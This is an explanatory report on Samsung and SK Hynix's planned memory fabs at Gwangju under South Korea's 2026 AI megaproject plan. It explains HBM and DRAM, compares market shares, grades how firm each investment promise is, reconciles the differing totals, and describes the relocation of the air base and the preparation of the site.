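# Samsung and SK Hynix Chip Fabs in South Korea's $880 Billion AI Plan

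## The plan, the two companies and the chips they make

South Korea's Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix are the world's two largest makers of memory chips, which hold the data a computer is using or has stored for later. They also make most of the specialised memory that sits beside AI processors. On 29 June 2026 the two companies said they would each build two new chip factories in the country's southwest, far from the industry's centre in the cities south of Seoul. The four factories are the largest part of an investment plan that President Lee Jae Myung presented the same day, with a headline value of at least 1,350 trillion won, about $880 billion. The plan matters to buyers outside Korea because memory is scarce and expensive in 2026, and data centres can't run AI processors without it.

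### The announcement of 29 June

Lee presented the plan at a public briefing at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. Samsung Electronics chairman Lee Jae-yong and SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won were beside him. SK Group is the conglomerate to which SK Hynix belongs. Companies are to put up most of the money. According to the government's own English account, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (Theresia, 2026), the state's role is mainly to speed up permits, find sites and bring in power and water.

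The $880 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's same-day report, Lee and Choi's *Samsung, SK prep record spending to sustain South Korea's AI lead*, and includes 800 trillion won for the four southwestern factories. The total is close to half of South Korea's 2024 GDP, which was a little under $1.9 trillion. The report equates it with about 5% of that GDP, but that percentage fits only one year's spending in a programme lasting about a decade.

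The government sorted the investments into three "megaprojects". The semiconductor project extends beyond the southwest. Yi (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub*, lists a packaging hub in the central region, where companies will join finished chips together, and a base for materials, parts and equipment in the southeast. The government also promised to help both companies finish the plants already under way at Yongin and elsewhere around the capital, aiming to double memory capacity within five years. Yi ties that target to the sites near Seoul, so Korea could in principle meet it before the southwest produces anything.

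Under the AI data centre project, SK, GS Group and the internet company Naver are to build centres with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in a first phase by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. The third project is meant to bring physical AI, which controls robots and other machines, into Korean factories quickly enough to make the country the world leader by 2030.

Lee described the three as parts of one loop. Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026) explains that data from factory floors would go to the data centres, and the results would go back into manufacturing and robotics. Lee also appointed an official inside the presidential office to oversee all three. Samsung's shares closed nearly 5% down that day and SK Hynix's 1.7% down, but the fall is weak evidence about the plan itself. Both had been falling since the previous Friday, and Lee and Choi mention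 a general worry that chipmakers are adding supply too fast.

### Wafers, fabs and the main kinds of memory

Chips start on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern memory plants. A fab, short for fabrication plant, builds circuits on blank wafers in layers. Machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and begin again, through hundreds of steps that take months. A finished wafer holds hundreds of identical chips, sometimes more, which the maker tests and cuts apart.

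The features on a chip are so small that a speck of dust can ruin it, so chips are made in a cleanroom, a sealed hall with constantly filtered air. The cleanroom's area limits how much equipment a fab can hold, which limits how many wafers it can process in a month. This monthly wafer capacity is the usual measure of a fab's size. A new building adds no capacity until equipment is installed, and companies normally fit out a large fab in phases over several years.

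Memory fabs mainly make DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power goes off. But DRAM is fast, so computers use it as working memory. NAND flash traps charge behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power. NAND is slower than DRAM, and much slower to write than to read, but it costs far less per bit. Phones use it to store photographs, and data centres buy it as solid-state drives. The two products need different manufacturing steps, so a company cannot switch a fab from one to the other without changing much of the equipment.

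High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM in which several chips are stacked, wired together vertically and placed beside an AI processor. The stacking happens after the wafer leaves the fab, usually in another plant. Because HBM and ordinary DRAM both start as DRAM wafers, a new DRAM fab in the southwest can supply wafers for either, and its owner can shift the balance as prices and orders change.

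### Why an AI accelerator needs HBM

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best known. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, the processor has to fetch weights from memory and calculate with them. It often finishes calculating before the next weights arrive and has to wait. In that case, the memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, limits how fast the model can produce tokens.

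Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a GPU on sale since 2025, has 288 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. At that rate, it can read its entire memory in 0.036 seconds, or about 28 times a second. If a model filled that memory and needed every weight for every token, the GPU could generate at most 28 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it did the arithmetic. Real services do much better in total, because they handle many users' requests with each pass through the weights and because many models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but their maximum speed still depends on the bandwidth.

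Ordinary server memory would lower that ceiling drastically. One module of DDR5, the standard type, makes 6,400 million transfers a second of eight bytes each, or about 51 gigabytes a second. Reading 288 gigabytes through it would take more than five and a half seconds. Even twelve modules working in parallel, a common arrangement in large servers, would need almost half a second, about thirteen times as long as the HBM takes.

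Most of the difference comes from the number of wires. A DDR5 module sends data over 64 lines, while each HBM stack in Blackwell Ultra uses 1,024, and the GPU has eight stacks. Engineers can fit that many connections only because the memory is millimetres from the processor, in the same package. Customers cannot add HBM later, so an accelerator maker that runs short of it cannot ship the product without it.

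HBM is only part of what makes the Korean fabs important to AI. AI servers also contain ordinary processors (CPUs), which use conventional DRAM, and their number is growing. According to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in ifeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), cloud AI systems used to have four GPUs for each CPU and now have two, and the ratio is heading towards one to one. Counterpoint attributes this to agentic AI, software that carries out tasks in many steps and gives the CPU more to do. In Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks, each CPU socket comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

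NAND also matters because systems that answer questions increasingly save the results of earlier computation for reuse, or search outside databases, and both require storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND together will absorb 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These are forecasts from a firm that tracks memory prices, and rising prices account for part of the increase. Even if the share were well below 68%, memory would be one of the largest costs of building AI systems, and extra DRAM of any kind would help buyers.

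### Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung Electronics makes phones, televisions and household appliances as well as chips. Its largest chip business is memory, which includes DRAM, NAND and HBM. It also designs processors and manufactures chips that other companies design. Its Korean memory fabs are at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul, and it has a long-standing chip site nearby at Giheung. It packages HBM further south, at Cheonan and Onyang in South Chungcheong Province.

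SK Hynix makes almost only memory chips. Its main site is in Icheon, also in Gyeonggi, and it has a second group of fabs in Cheongju, North Chungcheong. Part of its NAND business is Solidigm, an American subsidiary that grew out of Intel's NAND business. Samsung and SK Hynix have both chosen Yongin, between their older Gyeonggi sites, for their next large complexes. Both also run fabs in China.

Two research firms, TrendForce and Counterpoint, publish market shares every quarter. For DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, TrendForce's figures come from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), and Counterpoint's come from ifeng. For NAND, Counterpoint's figures come from its analyst Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, and TrendForce's come from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*. The Korean report gives combined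 revenue for SK Hynix and Solidigm but no percentage, so the share below is calculated by comparing that revenue with Samsung's.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Measured by | Samsung | SK Hynix | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, by revenue | TrendForce | 37.8% | 28.7% | 66.5% |
| DRAM, by revenue | Counterpoint | 38% | 29% | 67% |
| NAND, by revenue | TrendForce | 27.9% | about 17.6% | about 45.5% |
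| NAND, by revenue | Counterpoint | 28% | 19% | 47% |
| NAND, by bits shipped | Counterpoint | 24% | 21% | 45% |

The US government gives higher figures. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative published findings under Section 301, the part of US trade law that lets Washington put tariffs on practices it finds unreasonable. According to 정 (2026), *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목*, the Trade Representative found that two Korean companies hold over 70% of the world DRAM market and 51% of NAND, and attributed those shares to state support. Both figures are several points above the latest quarterly ones. The DRAM figure is also above the two companies' combined share of 65.8% in the third quarter of 2025, a TrendForce figure reported in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Washington probably used an older period or a different measure. By the quarterly figures,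 the two companies supply about two-thirds of the world's DRAM by value and a little under half of its NAND.

The two companies' combined share of DRAM revenue has barely moved in a year, but Samsung has overtaken SK Hynix. In the third quarter of 2025 SK Hynix led by 33.2% to 32.6%. By the second quarter of 2026 its share was down to 25% on Counterpoint's figures, before recovering to 29%. The price of ordinary DRAM probably explains much of the change. SK Hynix had been strong in HBM. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because revenue from standard DDR memory rose by 500%.

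The rest of the market belongs mostly to Micron, an American company with about 21% of DRAM revenue, and to CXMT of China with 9%.

Revenue shares are a poor guide to what a fab adds, though, when prices are rising this fast. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times that of a year earlier, while Counterpoint put the growth in bits shipped at only about 4%. NAND was similar. Choi concluded that "mix mattered more than volume", as the companies that gained share were those selling the most expensive drives, whatever the size of their fabs. New fabs would increase the number of bits, which has been growing slowly.

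### Why the government wanted fabs outside the Seoul area

Greater Seoul dominates South Korea's economy, and chipmaking is among the industries most concentrated there. The southwest, or Honam, comprises the city of Gwangju and the two Jeolla provinces. It has few large industrial sites and has long trailed the rest of the country. The day before the briefing, Lee wrote on X that Korea's development had been dazzling but had also created "severe imbalances and discrimination", and called for easing the concentration around the capital.

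Party politics also favours Honam. The region is a stronghold of Lee's Democratic Party, as Kim (2026) notes in *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*, and the president's approval rating had recently dropped to its lowest since he took office. In early July, Lee denied that the megaprojects were merely a favour to the provinces and said the country had no other way to come out on top in the next industrial revolution, according to 임 (2026) in *李대통령 "3대 메가프로젝트, 지방 시혜 아닌 역사적 결단*.

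There is also a commercial case for building outside Gyeonggi, based on land and electricity. Officials and business experts told Kim that the Gyeonggi complexes may fill up sooner than expected. The capital region already uses much more power than it generates, so each new fab there depends on long transmission lines from power stations on the coasts, and those lines are slow to build. Lee Jae-yong said at the briefing that Samsung had sped up investment at its existing sites and so had to start preparing the next one earlier. He called Gwangju the leading candidate, citing its electricity, water, workforce and the incentives on offer. The planned site is a military air base that is due to move, one of several places in and around the city that experts had suggested.

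Samsung's argument supports building in the southwest after Gyeonggi, but it gives much less reason to hurry there while Pyeongtaek and Yongin still have room. The government wants jobs in Honam soon, while the companies want to make memory wherever they can do it first. Government officials dismissed doubts about whether the region has enough power and water for large fabs, and argued that its solar and wind power would help the chipmakers with customers who want cleaner electricity. Chey was more guarded. He said that SK Hynix needs the extra capacity, but that a project on this scale takes "vast sites, along with sufficient power, water and skilled workers", and that the company's cluster in Gyeonggi had taken nine years to establish.

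## What Samsung and SK Hynix promised, and how firm each promise is

In writing, each company promised to spend 400 trillion won on two memory fabs in the southwest but left itself room to change the amount and timing. By early December, neither had announced a board decision on the fabs, a construction schedule, or the kind of memory the fabs would make.

### What the companies put in writing

Samsung disclosed its half of the promise to investors in a regulatory filing, *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026). The filing is a "fair disclosure", a notice that gives all investors the same information at the same time. Samsung allots 400 trillion won to Gwangju within a programme that runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2040, so the second Gwangju fab could open as late as 2040 without breaking the promise. Samsung left blank the form's spaces for the date of the board's resolution, the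 risk factors and the date of a progress report. In a closing note, the company describes the plan as "a guideline for reference" and warns that it may change with the market.

SK Hynix published its plan on its own news site. Song (2026), in *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*, reports that the money for the southwest is for "memory front-end processes", the chipmaking steps done on the wafer before packaging. The company will spend it in phases, depending on demand and on long-term supply contracts with customers, and expects to pay out of operating cash flow. Reuters reports that the spending also depends on board approvals. According to w.media's *SK Group announces US$ 1.36 trillion investment into South Korean expansion* (2026), the sum covers land and manufacturing equipment as well as the buildings.

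In August SK Hynix made a much firmer commitment to two other plants. Its board approved 35.2 trillion won for Y2, the second fab at Yongin, and 19.1 trillion won for M17, a new NAND fab in Cheongju, Edaily reported.

Even these board approvals are only first instalments. SK Hynix plans to spend 600 trillion won on four fabs at Yongin, an average of 150 trillion won each, so the board has approved a little under a quarter of what Y2 might cost. It has approved about the same share for M17, which chief executive Kwak No-jeong priced at 80 trillion won in July, according to a separate report by Song (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Another 21.6 Trillion Won Poured In* puts funding for the first Yongin fab at 31 trillion won, about a fifth of the average. Most of the rest is presumably for equipment, which a memory maker can order later or not at all. If the southwest follows the same pattern,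 the first board vote on a fab there will cover roughly 40 to 50 trillion won, out of an average of 200 trillion won per fab.

### Product, capacity and opening date

Neither company has given a monthly wafer capacity for the four fabs, or said whether they will make DRAM or NAND, or how much of any DRAM would go into HBM. The government calls them memory fabs, and Samsung mentions only a "global advanced semiconductor cluster" in its filing.

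SiliconANGLE's *South Korea launches $584B chip manufacturing initiative with Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) predicts that a sizable share of the capacity will go to RAM (here, DRAM). That is a reasonable guess, since SK Hynix justified its whole programme partly on the grounds that HBM needs more wafers and floor space than ordinary DRAM of the same capacity. SK Hynix has said that Y2 will make DRAM, including HBM, and that M17 will make NAND for data-centre drives. Neither company has been as specific about the southwest fabs, so nobody can yet calculate how much HBM they will add.

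The government's target of doubling memory capacity applies to the sites near Seoul, so it doesn't clarify the plans for the southwestern fabs either. The accounting firm Samil PwC's *Q&A로 보는 ‘3대 메가프로젝트’* (2026) specifies DRAM for the sites near Seoul, but only "memory" for the southwestern fabs.

The opening target comes from the government, which has scaled it back. In July the target was to have all four fabs running within four years (Chiang, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix race to make Gwangju memory hub operational*). By August it was to complete a first fab in 2029 (장, 2026, *광주 군공항 이전·반도체 산단 병행 추진…2029년 팹 1차 완공*). In September it was to begin volume production in June 2030, which *삼성·SK 호남 반도체…광주 군공항 '이전비용·한미협의·작전공백' 변수* (권, 2026) describes as the first phase of a memory fab. The August and September dates are compatible, since a building ready in 2029 could plausibly produce chips by mid-2030,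 but neither target includes having all four fabs running.

June 2030 is also when President Lee's five-year term ends. The presidential office said in July that it wanted the fabs finished within that term, according to Financial News' *靑 "국유지라 토지확보 리스크 적어"… 임기내 완공 목표* (2026). Samsung's filing gives only the 2040 end date of its wider programme, and SK Hynix's June plan gives no date for the southwest.

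### Five grades of firmness

Five grades describe how far a project has got:

1. Announced: a company or the government has named the plant in public.
2. Covered by a nonbinding agreement: the company has signed a document about the plant but can still walk away without penalty.
3. Permitted: the authorities have approved the plant or the industrial complex around it, so work can start.
4. Under construction: builders are at work on the plant itself. Levelling the land does not count.
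5. Producing: the plant makes chips or HBM stacks for sale.

The promise of four southwestern fabs reached the second grade of firmness within a day. On 30 June, Samsung, SK and the American packaging company Amkor signed a memorandum of understanding with five ministries in Gwangju (안, 2026, *삼성·SK, 서남권 896조원 투자…정부·기업 MOU 체결*). Such a memorandum records the parties' intentions but does not normally oblige anyone to build.

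A promise with a higher grade isn't always firmer, because a company can commit money before the paperwork is done. M17 is only at the first grade, but it has a product, a construction start in 2027, an opening date in the first half of 2029 and 19.1 trillion won approved by the board. Neither company has made a comparable commitment to the Gwangju fabs.

Most of the money for the Seoul area is for projects that predate the June plan. In January 2024 the two companies already intended to spend 622 trillion won on chip sites in Gyeonggi by 2047, 500 trillion from Samsung and 122 trillion from SK Hynix, according to Asia Business Daily's *Where Will Samsung's 500 Trillion and SK's 122 Trillion Complex Investments Be*. By November 2025 SK Hynix had raised its figure for Yongin to 600 trillion won, as Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won* reported. In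 June it repeated that figure but moved the fourth fab's completion date from 2045 to 2033.

SK Hynix's Yongin budget grew almost fivefold while the number of fabs stayed at four. The company attributes the growth to inflation and to looser limits on floor area, which allowed more cleanroom on the same land. The comparison is rough because SK Hynix's explanation excludes the cost of installing equipment, while the June plan includes equipment.

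Samsung's plans for a fifth line at Pyeongtaek and a six-fab complex at Yongin also predate the June briefing. Verdict's *Samsung pledges $310bn for semiconductors* (2025) reported that Samsung planned to have the Pyeongtaek line running by 2028. Site works at Yongin were due to begin in October, according to Ko (2026), in *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*. SK Hynix had also announced P&T7, its new HBM packaging plant in Cheongju, before the briefing. RTTNews' *SK Hynix to invest 19 tln won* gives a construction start in April 2026 and completion by the end of 2027. Samsung has moved quickly on packaging in the central region since June, breaking ground on three projects on 12 November with a ceremony at Onyang, as 안 reported.

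| Company and place | Plant and product | Sum, trillion won | Target date | New in June 2026? | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Gwangju | Two memory fabs, type of memory not stated | 400 | First output June 2030 (government); programme ends 2040 (Samsung) | Yes | 2, nonbinding agreement |
| SK Hynix, Gwangju | Two memory fabs, type of memory not stated | 400 | First output June 2030 (government); none from SK Hynix | Yes | 2, nonbinding agreement |
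| Samsung, Cheonan and Onyang | HBM packaging | 56 | Not stated in June | Expansion of existing sites | 4, under construction at Onyang |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju (P&T7) | HBM packaging | About 20 | End of 2027 | No | 4, going by the published schedule |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju (M17) | NAND fab | 80 | First half of 2029 | Yes | 1, announced, with 19.1 trillion won approved |
| SK Hynix, Yongin | Four fabs; DRAM, including HBM, at the second | 600 | Fourth fab by 2033 | No, but 12 years earlier | 4 for the first fab |
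| Samsung, Pyeongtaek | Fifth line | Part of 1,650 | 2028 | No | 4, under construction |
| Samsung, Yongin | Six fabs, memory and contract chipmaking | Part of 1,650 | Construction of first fab by 2028 | No, but final fab seven years earlier | 3, permitted |

None of these plants is producing yet. The two largest new items, worth 800 trillion won, are also among the least advanced.

### The site-entry agreements

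Since June, the promise has become more definite about location. SK Hynix named no site at the briefing. On 6 July the presidential office chose the airport in Gwangju that houses the air base, and expected both companies to build there, according to Lee (2026), in *Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub*. The planned complex covers 8.26 million square metres, and the air force still has to leave the airport.

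In August the companies signed an agreement on the complex's power supply with the state utility Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the climate and energy ministry and the regional government. They promised to use the electricity and pay part of the cost of the first power lines and substation, as 한 (2026) reported in *전남광주통합특별시, '호남권·용인 반도체 메가프로젝트 전력공급' 협약 체결*. The agreement is stronger evidence of their intentions than the June memorandum because it commits them to spending some of their own money on the site, but it does not commit them to building a fab.

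The next documents, the site-entry agreements, were expected in October, then in December, and now in January. In September the regional government hoped to sign with SK Hynix the following month, according to *SK는 부지·삼성은 속도 각기 다른 전략… 호남 반도체 투자 구체화* (이, 2026). On 30 November, *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (Nam, 2026) reported that both companies were expected to sign within weeks. By 9 December the parties had moved the ceremony to the second week of January, most likely the 7th, according to *이재용·최태원, 내년 1월 7일 광주行 유력…호남 반도체 드라이브* (박, 2026). They apparently moved it because of KEPCO's timetable for starting work on a substation. A delay of a few weeks matters little in itself, and both chairmen are expected to attend.

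The land ministry and the state-run Korea Land & Housing Corporation will sign the agreements alongside the chipmakers. Nam expects the agreements to set out which land each company gets and what infrastructure it will use. According to Park, Samsung is to take 3.97 million square metres in the south of the site and SK Hynix 3.31 million in the north, together 88% of the complex. An industry official told Nam that the agreements are unlikely to contain construction schedules or production capacity. They will be nonbinding, with formal contracts to follow. Signing them will therefore leave the fabs at the second grade, where they have been since 30 June.

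Nam argues that the companies would still find it hard to back out, because a ministry and a state corporation will have signed and the land will have named tenants. Abandoning a plot that the government had cleared for Samsung or SK Hynix would publicly humiliate the president, and both companies need his government's help at Yongin. President Lee told reporters the day before Nam's report that the country was "past the point of leaving things to companies alone". But a company could keep its plot and leave it empty for a few years, and nothing Nam describes would prevent that. Another industry official told Nam that chipmakers would expand according to market conditions, however committed the government was.

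Both companies behave as if they want the site. SK Hynix asked for as much land as possible and met regional officials nine times between July and September. A Samsung president, Kim Yong-kwan, said in August that preparations for the southwest would start much earlier than planned. 이 took both details from material released by the regional government, which wants to show progress. Chey visited the air base in October and hinted that SK Hynix might build there and at Yongin at the same time. But an industry source told 권 that companies can fix the timing and scale of their spending only once the power and water plans are definite.

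### How the totals fit together

Reports put the plan's total at anywhere from 900 trillion to 4,755 trillion won. Most of these totals are correct, but they differ because they count different parties' spending. In the table below, the government's figures come from Lee and Choi, SiliconANGLE, Samil PwC and Theresia, and the companies' figures come from Samsung's filing, Song, w.media and Argus Media's *S Korea's Samsung, SK unveil $2.3 trillion chip plans* (2026). The regional split comes from a Pusan National University briefing, *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑* (2026).

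| Total, trillion won | What it counts | Parts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | Fabs and data centres | 800 southwestern fabs + 550 data centres | Data centres by 2029; none for the fabs |
| 900 | Chips only | 800 + 81 HBM packaging + up to 20 from Gwangju and South Jeolla | None |
| 1,461 | Government plan, by Samil PwC's count | 800 + 81 + 550 + 30 chip research | 15 years for the research; otherwise mixed |
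| 1,558 | Government plan, by the presidential office's count | No breakdown | None |
| 896 | Everything in the southwest | SK 470 + Samsung 425 + Amkor 1 | None |
| 1,100 | SK Hynix | Yongin 600 + Cheongju 100 + southwest 400 | In phases, no end date |
| 2,100 | SK Group | SK Hynix 1,100 + data centres 1,000 | Data centres by 2035 |
| 2,450 | Samsung's filing | Chips about 2,100 + other businesses about 350 | 2026–2040 |
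| 2,655 | Samsung's announcement | Pyeongtaek and Yongin 2,030 + southwest 425 + central region 140 + southeast 60 | None |

The presidential office's total is 97 trillion won higher than Samil PwC's. Investment in robots and other physical AI might account for the difference, since PwC's list has no sum for it, but the office has not explained its total. In the southwest, the 96 trillion won beyond the four fabs goes to data centres and packaging, according to *South Korea's southwest chip hub grows from memory fabs* (Wang, 2026).

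SK Hynix's three sites add up to 1,100 trillion won. The data centres are additional, although Yi reported that the 1,100 trillion included them. Chey told the briefing that SK would invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year in Korea over the next ten years. At exactly 100 trillion won a year, the group's 2,100 trillion would take 21 years. SK will have to spend at about twice that rate, or much of the money will come after 2036.

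Samsung's two totals are harder to reconcile. The filing may cover fewer companies than the 2,655 trillion won, because Samil PwC's outline of the wider plan includes Samsung affiliates that make batteries and ships. That doesn't explain why the announcement lists 2,030 trillion won for Pyeongtaek and Yongin, while the filing lists 1,650 trillion for Yongin and all of Samsung's existing chip sites. The filing is the better guide, since Samsung gave it to investors and put dates on it. Its chip figures also nearly add up. The 1,650 trillion won for those sites and 400 trillion for Gwangju leave about 50 trillion, close to the 56 trillion Reuters reports for HBM plants in Cheonan and Onyang.

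Adding the government's totals to the companies' would count the 800 trillion won twice. Samil PwC puts the two groups' combined plans at 4,755 trillion won and warns that this includes some earlier investment. SK Hynix had already announced about 620 trillion of its 1,100 trillion won before June, in the Yongin plan and P&T7, so roughly 480 trillion is new. Samsung's earlier commitments can't be separated from its new ones, but its planned annual spending has risen. In November 2025 it promised 450 trillion won over five years, or 90 trillion a year. The June filing works out at about 163 trillion won a year for 15 years.

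Comparing the companies' announcement with a newspaper report from that morning helps show how settled the plan was. The Korea Economic Daily expected the two groups to promise up to 2,000 trillion won over ten years and to build four or five fabs each around Gwangju, according to Kang and Kim (2026), in *Samsung, SK reportedly to invest $1.3 trillion over 10 years*. At the briefing that afternoon, the companies announced two fabs each and group totals that came to more than twice the newspaper's sum. The newspaper's fab count may have been wrong, or it may have come from a longer list that included later phases.

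### The sums in dollars and as a share of GDP

The figure for the four fabs has stayed at 800 trillion won since June, but its dollar value has risen because the won has strengthened. At the rate Reuters used on 29 June, 1,542.9 won to the dollar, it was worth about $518 billion. By mid-July the won had risen to about 1,503 to the dollar, and Chiang gave the figure as $532.4 billion. At 1,333 won to the dollar it would be $600 billion, even if the companies promised no more fabs. A stronger won helps the companies a little, since they buy much of a fab's equipment from abroad and would pay less for it in won.

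The plan's annual share of GDP depends on the spending period as well as the exchange rate. Lee and Choi's figure of 5% holds only if the companies spend the $880 billion evenly over ten years, at $88 billion a year, and nobody has promised an even pace. If the companies finish the first 550 trillion won of data centres by the end of 2029, those alone will cost about $100 billion a year, more than 5% of GDP. Samsung's 400 trillion won for Gwangju, spread over the 15 years in its filing, comes to only about 27 trillion won a year, or $17 billion.

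*South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026) has the same problem when it compares the 800 trillion won with the government's annual budget of about 728 trillion. The 800 trillion is larger, but Samsung and SK Hynix have not promised to spend it in one year, or in any particular number of years before 2040.

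## Preparing the Gwangju site: land, power and water

The four fabs are to be built on an air base that fighter jets still use. The air force has to leave and builders have to prepare the ground before Samsung or SK Hynix can make chips there. The complex will eventually need as much electricity as four or five large nuclear reactors generate. The government wants to do much of this work in parallel and begin production in June 2030. It needs only about a quarter of the site to meet that date, so the target is more realistic than it first looks, but the schedule leaves almost no room for delay.

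### What a memory fab needs from a site

According to *'250만평 국유지' 광주 군공항 반도체 산단…부지 확보 강점, 전력·용수 난제* (이 and 김, 2026), an advanced fab normally takes up 660,000 to 1.3 million square metres. Its suppliers also want plots nearby. The ground must be flat, and it must be firm because the machines that print circuits on wafers position them to within a few nanometres, and vibration spoils the result.

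A fab needs continuous power because an interruption of a few minutes can ruin many of the wafers in process. Much of the electricity runs pumps, chillers and the fans that circulate the cleanroom's air.

Fabs also use a great deal of water, much of it to rinse wafers between steps. Tap water would leave minerals on the chips, so a treatment plant first turns it into ultrapure water by removing almost everything dissolved or floating in it. In an October report on the Gwangju complex, 권 stressed that the water source and pipelines have to be ready when the fab is, since finishing the building early doesn't help without them. Samsung can add a fab quickly at Pyeongtaek, where the power lines, water mains and roads already exist. At its Yongin complex, it has to wait for all of these and for landowners to be compensated. Gwangju also lacks this infrastructure, but the state already owns the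 land.

### Why the government chose the air base

Officials and the two companies' top executives chose the air base at a meeting with President Lee on 6 July, a week after the announcement. The president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the companies had judged it the most suitable of the candidate sites in Honam, as 임 reported. Neither 임 nor The Korea Times' *Military airport in Gwangju selected as site for chip cluster* (2026) names the other candidates, so outsiders can't compare them with the air base. The selection process was probably short, since Samsung's chairman had already called Gwangju the leading candidate on 29 June.

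Kang said the base was chosen because it offers about 8.26 million square metres in one piece and, as an airfield, is already level, which should shorten the site works. The base also has an advantage over Yongin in being state-owned, which the presidential office argued makes the land less risky to secure, according to Financial News.

The idea of building a chip cluster on the air base predates the megaprojects. 이 and 김 obtained a 2022 study by the Gwangju Jeonnam Research Institute, a regional policy institute, that raised the possibility. It was hypothetical at the time because nobody knew whether the air force would leave.

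Two fabs at the upper end of the usual size would need about 2.6 million square metres. The plots reportedly planned for Samsung in the south and SK Hynix in the north each have room for at least one more fab, which is consistent with SK Hynix's request for as much land as possible. If the companies want even more, the government may add neighbouring land to the complex.

The ground is level but still needs work. In November, trucks were carrying soil from an apartment building site elsewhere in the city, which Nam reports will be used as fill to reinforce the ground at the complex. The government also has to lift or redraw several restrictions on the land: the military protection zone, the flight safety zone and the green belt, where the law limits building.

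### Moving the fighter wing

The air force's 1st Fighter Wing is based in Gwangju. On 10 August Lee ordered the defence ministry to move the base's functions temporarily to other airfields by the middle of 2028. *삼성·SK 사장들, 빨리 추진돼 놀랐다"…靑, 광주 군공항 2028년 이전* (박, 2026) reports that a senior presidential official gave a looser deadline the same day. The official said that, after several working meetings, "within 2028" was the earliest they could manage, and going faster would be hard. Lee's deadline is therefore up to six months earlier than the official's.

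The wing is to move temporarily to Yecheon, Seosan, Chungju and perhaps other bases, so that the government can empty the Gwangju base before a new one is ready at Muan, west of Gwangju. The government hopes to complete the Muan base by the end of 2032, which means the wing would spend about four and a half years at the temporary bases. Air bases usually move only after the new base is built, which on these dates would keep the Gwangju runway in use until 2033.

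The Chinese news site Huanqiu, citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reported that people in and around the armed forces saw dispersal as the most realistic way to clear the base in two years. But they worried that it would split up training equipment and support crews, make pilot training less effective and cost extra money.

Defence specialists raised similar objections on 15 September at a National Assembly forum on the site, which Kwon attended. Kim Jae-beom, who heads a centre at Yonsei University's aerospace strategy institute, said he did not oppose the policy but asked who would answer for national security if something went wrong on such a tight timetable. Lim Cheol-gyun of the Korea Research Institute for Strategy wanted the government to drop its fixed target year and first establish how much of Gwangju's capability the other bases could reproduce. Shin Da-wit of the Korea Institute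 for Defense Analyses, which is state-funded, said a goal can be necessary even if its dates are not achievable. Shin asked for a single roadmap covering military readiness, the talks with Washington, the return of land and the date when builders can use it.

All three objected to the pace or the planning, but none argued that the base should stay. Their doubts matter to the chipmakers because the defence ministry will have a good reason to keep some aircraft at Gwangju for longer if the other airfields can't take over its work by mid-2028.

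### The American zones and the clean-up

The South Korean air force shares Gwangju air base with the United States. It is one of five "collocated operating bases" in the country, from which American aircraft can fly in a war or an emergency. Park (2026), in *Gwangju Airport semiconductor hub plan risks new Korea-US friction*, pointed out in July that Seoul would have to consult Washington closely before redeveloping it. The US keeps only supply facilities and a few non-combat staff there, but its forces have trained at the base this year. It holds some of the land under the 1966 Status of Forces Agreement, which governs US troops in South Korea, and has to return that land formally before anyone can build on it.

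Yoon Young-dae, who advises the city of Daegu on moving its own military facilities, told the September forum that these zones, which the US uses alone or shares, cover about 520,000 pyeong (1.7 million square metres). That is about a fifth of the complex. Yoon added that the two governments also have to agree on how replacement facilities will do the same job.

Presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom told reporters on 10 July that talks with Washington and US Forces Korea had begun, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo. When Lee set the mid-2028 deadline a month later, US Forces Korea declined to comment on what it called a host nation's policy. *Gwangju Air Base transfer deadline weakens Korea's hand with US* (Park, 2026) reports that defence experts criticised Lee for announcing a hard date unilaterally. The US could ask for more in the negotiations if it knows when Korea needs a deal.

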